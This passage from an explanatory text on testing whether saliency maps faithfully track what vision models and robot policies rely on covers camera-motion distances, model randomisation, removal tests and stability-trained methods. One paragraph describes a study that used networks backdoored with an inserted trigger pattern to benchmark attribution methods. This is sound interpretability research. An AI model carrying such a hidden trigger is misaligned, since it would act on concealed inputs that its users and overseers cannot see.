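Each trial then compares two maps. The camera either stays still or turns, and the second map comes either from the same network or from the other one. The two networks rely on different things, so we know for every pair whether reliance changed. The pans should range from 1 to 30 degrees, and some trials should also move the camera sideways, so that near and distant objects shift by different amounts.

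The first round should use the true outlines of the cup and the door in place of saliency maps. Any errors then come from the distance or the alignment. The second round uses real maps from Grad-CAM, RISE and other methods, so any additional errors come from the maps. Both rounds should include central blobs and edge filters as controls.

A suitable score is the probability that a random pair with a change of reliance has a larger distance than a random pair without one, counting ties as half. In the four cases of the cup example, the raw distances are 149 and 0 pixels with a change, and 0 and 149 without one, so the raw EMD scores 0.5, which is chance level. The compensated distance scores 1. Scores on real maps will fall between these two, and they should be reported separately for each pan angle, since a method that works at 5 degrees may fail at 25.

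The experiment should also compute the Pearson correlation after the same alignment. With perfect alignment, the correlation could detect a switch from the cup to the door as well as the EMD does, with much less computation. The EMD should do better when the alignment is off by a few pixels or the maps are very compact. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use it for this purpose.

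## What a small distance does not show about an explanation

In the experiment just described, covering each object shows in advance what each network relies on. With a real model, people usually have only the maps. A near-zero compensated distance after the camera turns does not guarantee that the map followed the object. Even if it did, the explanation may not be stable, and a stable explanation may still be wrong.

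A small compensated distance doesn't prove that the map moved with anything in the scene. Like a flat map, a regular pattern that stays fixed in the frame can score close to zero wherever the camera points. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes grid-like patterns in the saliency maps of vision transformers that stay much the same from image to image. A map of only vertical lines 16 pixels apart would have a compensated distance of at most about 8 pixels after any sideways slide, because every line in the shared field of view would have another line nearby.

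### A map that ignores the model

An edge detector's output follows the scene, even though it doesn't depend on the model. The detector marks the places where brightness changes sharply, so when the image shifts, the marks shift with it.

In case B of the cup example, the camera pans 25 degrees and the model keeps relying on the cup. If the cup and the door have equally strong vertical edges when seen at the image centre, the cup's share of the edge map rises from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent during the pan, because edges 25 degrees off the axis appear 1.10 times as tall. About 5 per cent of the mass has to move 149 pixels, which gives a compensated distance of about 7 pixels. This small distance makes the edge map look like an excellent explanation. In case C, however, the camera is still and the model switches from the cup to the door, yet the edge map doesn't change, because the image is the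 same.

The edge detector also produces the same map for a network that identifies the cup's colour and one that identifies the door's, so the distance between its maps gives no information about either network. Real explanation methods use the model, but their maps may still depend more on the outlines in the picture than on what the model learned.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. They used networks trained to respond to a trigger, a small pattern inserted into the image, so they knew which pixels had caused the network's answer. They scored each map by its average L1 distance from a mask of the trigger. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, which is some evidence that the maps contained information about the networks. But only one, a 2013 method that covers parts of the image, consistently beat a blank map.

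A saliency map can have a larger average error than a blank map and still show a person exactly where the trigger is. If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.02, while a map that marks the trigger perfectly but assigns 0.03 to every other pixel has an error of 0.029. The edge detector is the more useful control for a moving camera, because the earth mover's distance (EMD) is undefined for a blank map.

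### Randomising the model

A more direct test is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for image classifiers and found that some methods gave maps that hardly depended on the learned weights. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the test to agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each agent has one output per action, which estimates the future reward for taking it.

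They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and made a new saliency map for the same game frame. Then they randomised the earlier layers as well, one at a time down to the input, and compared each new map with the original by rank correlation, SSIM and a correlation of local edge directions. They did this with five perturbation methods on 1,000 frames of each game. The maps should become very different from the original, because the randomised agent can no longer play the game.

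Most of the methods passed. The clearest exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps barely changed when the output layer lost its weights. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's score, instead of all the scores together, made the maps depend much more on the weights. The original formula adds up the squared changes in every output, so it shows that blurring a region changes the outputs, but not whether that region supports the action the agent took.

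By two of the measures, LIME's maps for the trained and randomised agents differed as they should, but their edge directions stayed very similar. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME hides the same segments of the picture for both agents, so the segment borders appear in both maps. This is a mild form of the edge-detector problem, because the segments come from the picture and will follow the scene whatever the agent does.

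Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map could still mark the wrong places. Huber and colleagues therefore also started from a fully obscured frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient pixels. If a map is faithful, the agent's output should recover quickly, so they measured the area under the recovery curve, where a larger area is better.

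| Pac-Man, estimated value | Frame obscured with black | Frame obscured with random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map made by covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Map made by covering patches in grey | close to a random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The black-patch maps look very good when the test also uses black, and worse than random maps when it uses noise. The grey-patch maps do the reverse. No method does well on every version. A removal test therefore needs at least two kinds of removal, and none of them should be the one used to produce the map.

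### Testing the story told about a map

Even a faithful map shows only which parts of the image the model relies on. People then add their own explanation of what the model is doing there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. In all 46, researchers treated salient areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

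Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They changed the state of the game instead of painting over pixels, so the game could have produced every image. They used three kinds of saliency map, with agents trained on Breakout and Amidar.

In Breakout, players can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to the top. A saliency map that highlights the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel was weaker when the tunnel was on the left and stronger when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern. The saliency therefore depended partly on the tunnel's position.

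This closely resembles a test with a moving camera, and a large compensated distance would have been the correct result. The map may have been accurate. The agent may have learned something about one side of the screen, and people explained it incorrectly.

Amidar, a maze game with enemies, gives the opposite result. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. The saliency on the score stayed very similar over time in every version, but the agents collected different amounts of reward, often because they died early. The correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant in only one case.

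The saliency maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it affected play, but they didn't show how it mattered. The EMD between maps from the normal and altered games could be close to zero even if the agent played much worse, because the score changed value while staying in the same place on the screen. Similarly, a robot in a kitchen might keep relying on a cup while switching from picking it up to steering around it, with no change in the map.

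The third claim, which had seemed clear to people watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for the five enemies, and none of the effects was significant. They conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. Huber and colleagues point out that these tests still rely on people inspecting the maps, both to think of the claims and to check them.

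### The same output with a different map

An explanation can also change when nothing about the model's behaviour has. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built two networks for recognising handwritten digits. The first reads pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second reads the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0. They adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to cancel the difference. If a unit in the first network computes w·x + b, and the input changes to x + m, then a new constant b − w·m gives

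w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Every later layer gets the same numbers as before, so the two networks always give the same output. Their gradients are also the same, but some popular methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, and the pixel values differ.

Suppose a bright cup has pixel value 0.9, a dark door has 0.1, and the gradient is 1 at both. Multiplying pixel value by gradient gives 0.9 and 0.1, so 90 per cent of the mass is on the cup. If we first subtract 1 from the pixels, the products are −0.1 and −0.9, and taking absolute values puts 90 per cent of the mass on the door. The cup and door are 149 pixels apart, so the EMD between the two maps is 0.8 × 149 ≈ 119 pixels, although the two networks give the same output for every image. Either map could follow the scene perfectly when the camera turns, so we can't use a small compensated distance to decide which one to believe.

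Integrated Gradients has the same problem if its reference, the blank image it starts from, is all zeros, because zero means black for one network and white for the other. Using the darkest pixel value as the reference fixes this when the same number is added to every pixel, but Kindermans and colleagues made that version fail too by adding a checkerboard pattern instead. Averaging maps over many noisy copies of the input doesn't help, because the average has the same fault as the underlying method.

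A camera adjusting its exposure is a different case, because a network's output may really change when it receives a brighter image. When two pipelines prepare images differently, for example after a software update to a robot, their maps may disagree for that reason alone, so it is safest to compare maps only when the input scaling and the reference image are the same.

### When a large distance is correct

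A large compensated distance can also be correct, since a new viewpoint can change what a model relies on. Viewpoint can matter a lot to robot policies. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* tested a policy trained with a fixed camera, which completed 91.1 per cent of simulated tasks from that viewpoint but only 16.8 per cent from other viewpoints, although the objects, the instruction and the robot's starting position were the same. Success was lowest, at 1.1 per cent, when the camera's distance changed, and was 45.7 per cent when only its orientation changed.

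These figures are for a policy without a wrist camera, and the drop can be much smaller with one. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, found that moving the scene camera lowered performance by 67 percentage points for a policy without a wrist view and by 19 for one with both views. When they blacked out the scene camera completely, one policy with a wrist view still solved two-thirds of the tasks with moved cameras. Without the wrist view, it solved almost none. When a policy has a wrist view, a large EMD between its maps of the scene camera might therefore have little to do with what the robot does.

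A faithful map of the failing policy should change with the viewpoint. If the map stayed on the cup while success fell from 91 to 17 per cent, it would obscure the failure, or at least not explain it. Recording the policy's outputs alongside the maps is how to distinguish an unstable explanation method from a change in the policy's behaviour.

| Model's output | Small compensated distance | Large compensated distance |
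| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | the model may still rely on the same object, or the map may ignore the model | the method may be unstable, or the model may reach the same answer from different evidence |
| Changes | the model may use the same object differently, or the map may miss the change | the model has probably changed, and the map may be showing it |

None of the four cells is conclusive, but each suggests what to test next. The comparison also needs an output that should stay the same when the camera moves. The policies that Huang and colleagues studied give movement commands relative to the robot's base, so the right command doesn't depend on where the scene camera is. If the commands were relative to the camera, the right command would change with the view, as it does when steering a car.

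Comparing only the final answer is too crude, because a classifier can label both frames "cup" while its confidence falls from 99 to 51 per cent. It is better to compare the score that the saliency map explains, and to check how much that score varies between repeated frames from a still camera.

### When a map should move with the image

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write equivariance, the requirement that a map move with its image, as

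A(t(X)) ≈ t(A(X)),

where X is the image, t is a shift, rotation or similar change, and A is the saliency map.

A gradient map moves exactly with the image if t only moves pixels, without losing any, and the model gives the same output F before and after the move for *every* image. Differentiating F(t(X)) = F(X) with respect to each pixel shows that the gradient at a pixel's new position equals the gradient at its old one.

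If the outputs match for only two frames, the gradients can still differ, because a gradient describes how the output changes when the image changes slightly. A model can be 90 per cent sure that both frames show a cup but rely on different parts of the cup in each. Equivariance is therefore a reasonable requirement when the model's answer is stable for all images close to the original. Wróbel and colleagues justify it this way, and only for small transformations. The requirement isn't reasonable for a model that has to say which object is on the left, or after a camera movement that reveals another side of the cup.

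The architecture of ordinary networks also breaks the condition. A convolutional network usually skips positions, moving by a step called the stride. Five layers with a stride of 2 produce cells 32 pixels wide. Shifting the image by 32 pixels moves each cell's content to the next cell, but after a 16-pixel shift the network samples the cup at different points and may respond differently. An 8-pixel shift causes the same problem for a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, because the patches then cut the cup into different pieces. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so even a 16-pixel shift changes their calculations.

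The image border causes another difference. Filters at the edge extend past the image, so programs usually fill in the missing values with zeros. A cup near the border therefore produces different activations from the same cup in the middle, even when the whole cup is in the frame.

A simple check is to shift a still image by a whole cell and by half a cell, keeping the object away from the border. If the compensated distance is much larger for the half-cell shift, the network's sampling is probably responsible. The map may still be faithful, because the sampling may also have changed the network's output, and a faithful map should reflect that change.

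### Methods tuned for stability

People who want maps to follow the scene can build this into the explanation method or train the model for it. One 2026 preprint takes the first approach, and another takes the second.

DAVE, the method by Wróbel and colleagues, changes how the explanation is computed without changing the model. Many layers of a vision transformer multiply their input by weights that themselves depend on the input, so the gradient has two parts. One part treats the weights as fixed, and the other accounts for how they change with the input. DAVE drops the second part, which tends to be unstable. It then applies small random shifts, rotations of up to 20 degrees and mirror flips to the image, makes a map for each version, reverses the shift, rotation or flip in each map, and averages the maps. It also adds noise to the images to smooth the result, then multiplies the average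 by the pixel values.

To test whether the maps find the correct object, Wróbel and colleagues put four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of each map's positive mass fell on the correct photograph. A uniform map would get 25 per cent. DAVE got 66 per cent on one network, against 54 for the best competitor, but only 60 against 58 on another. They also deleted pixels in order, starting with the least salient, and the networks' confidence stayed highest with DAVE's ranking. This supports the claim that the pixels DAVE ignores don't matter much, but it is weaker evidence that DAVE ranks the remaining pixels correctly.

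Averaging can make a map equivariant whether or not it is faithful. The averaged map is the mean of t⁻¹(A(t(X))) over a complete set of transformations, such as all sideways shifts that wrap around at the border. Shifting the image by s first only reorders the combined shifts, so the average is the same map shifted by s. The proof does not depend on the model. Averaging leaves an edge map unchanged, and it turns a blob fixed at the image centre into a uniform map, which is perfectly equivariant but useless as an explanation.

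DAVE averages only over small shifts and rotations, so this guarantee is approximate. Still, part of DAVE's stability comes from the averaging, which would also stabilise a poor underlying method. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour. Removing them may give a clearer picture of the object, but if the model's answer depends on where the patch borders fall, the map will understate that dependence. Because DAVE multiplies by the pixel values at the end, the constant-shift argument of Kindermans and colleagues should also apply to it.

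Jiao and colleagues instead train the model. Their method searches an image for a small set of regions that is enough to support the model's answer, adding one region at a time. It then transforms the image and penalises the model if the corresponding regions aren't also the best choices in the transformed version. They argue that the usual approach of training for agreement between gradient-based maps can make the maps match even when the evidence behind the model's answers differs between the two images.

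The table gives their results for a vision transformer on 100 categories of photographs. Stability is the overlap between the highlighted regions before and after a mirror flip, with a penalty for large regions. Insertion measures how quickly the model's answer returns as salient regions are restored, and deletion measures how much of the answer remains as those regions are removed.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
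| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC, matches gradient-based maps | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC, matches gradient-based maps | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

Neither of the older methods improved stability here, and CGC's deletion score became much worse. The new method did better on all three map measures and lost little accuracy. But the search already favors regions that support the answer on their own and whose removal weakens it. Insertion and deletion measure nearly the same thing, so those scores aren't independent evidence of faithfulness.

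The gains mostly disappear when the maps come from a gradient-based method that played no part in the training. The share of images where the map's peak fell on the object rose from 82.4 to 89.1 per cent for the search method's own maps, but went from 86.6 to 86.4 per cent for the gradient-based method. Accuracy on transformed images improved by an average of only 0.55 percentage points for one convolutional network and 0.33 for another. The preprint still contains notes about missing quantitative support, so its results are provisional.

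Training a model to produce stable maps makes their stability less informative. The maps may agree because the model relies on the same evidence in each view, or only because the training made them agree.

Huang and colleagues show how such a penalty can shrink a real difference. The models they study predict future video frames as well as the robot's actions, and the predicted frames should differ between two cameras even when the actions are the same. If a penalty of strength λ pushes two predictions together although their correct values differ, the best compromise shrinks the difference to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its true size. With λ = 2, that fraction is 0.111, and a small test network trained this way produced 0.116. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to outputs that shouldn't depend on the camera.

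The same algebra would apply to saliency scores that are free to adjust. Suppose a model relies on a cup's handle for 90 per cent of its decision from one side and 10 per cent from the other. With λ = 2, the two scores for the handle would differ by 9 percentage points instead of 80. The compensated distance would be small because training had reduced the difference between the scores, even though the model's reliance on the handle still changed with the view.

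### A combined test

The compensated distance is more informative when combined with tests of what it doesn't measure. The following procedure assumes two frames from a moving camera, each with a saliency map that highlights the cup.

1. Choose one output that should stay the same when the camera moves, such as the score for "cup". Record it in both frames, and in several frames from a still camera to see how much it normally varies.
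2. Compute the compensated distance between the two maps. Do the same for an edge map and for a central blob.
3. Randomise the model layer by layer, starting with the output, and make new maps of the same frames. The EMD between the trained and randomised maps of one frame should be well above the distance between repeated maps. If both maps are hazy, check their correlation too, because the EMD between hazy maps is always small.
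4. Compute the compensated distance for the fully randomised model. If it is as small as the trained model's, following the scene requires no learning, and the small distance is no evidence about what the model learned.
5. Remove the cup from both frames and measure the change in the output. Then remove an object of similar size that the map doesn't mark. Use at least two kinds of removal, such as filling the gap with the tablecloth and replacing the cup with a bowl.

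In a simulator or a real kitchen, taking the cup out of the scene is better than painting over it, because painting adds new edges. The rest of the scene should stay the same. If taking the cup away also moves the robot's gripper, we can't tell which change affected the output.

Suppose the compensated distance is 6 pixels for the model's maps, 7 for the edge map and 9 for the randomised model. A distance of 6 pixels is by itself almost no evidence of what the model relies on. Now suppose the model's score for "cup" is 0.90 before the pan and 0.88 after it. Removing the cup lowers these scores to 0.08 and 0.11, while removing the door changes each by at most 0.01. Together, these results are good evidence that the model relies on the cup in both frames, and most of that evidence comes from the removals.

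Other results need different readings:

| Compensated distance | Output after the camera moves | Effect of removing the cup | Most likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small | same | large in both frames | the model still relies on the cup |
| small | same | small in both frames | the map follows the scene, not the model |
| small | changed | large in both frames | the model uses the cup differently |
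| large | same | large in both frames | the method is unstable, or the saliency moved within the cup or to a second object |
| large | same or changed | large in the first frame only | the model has stopped relying on the cup |

A map can be right even when removing the object it marks has little effect. If the model can recognise the scene from either the cup or its saucer, removing one may change little, even though the model uses both. Removing both would show this. For the last row, repeating the test on the object the second map marks would show whether the model now relies on that object instead.
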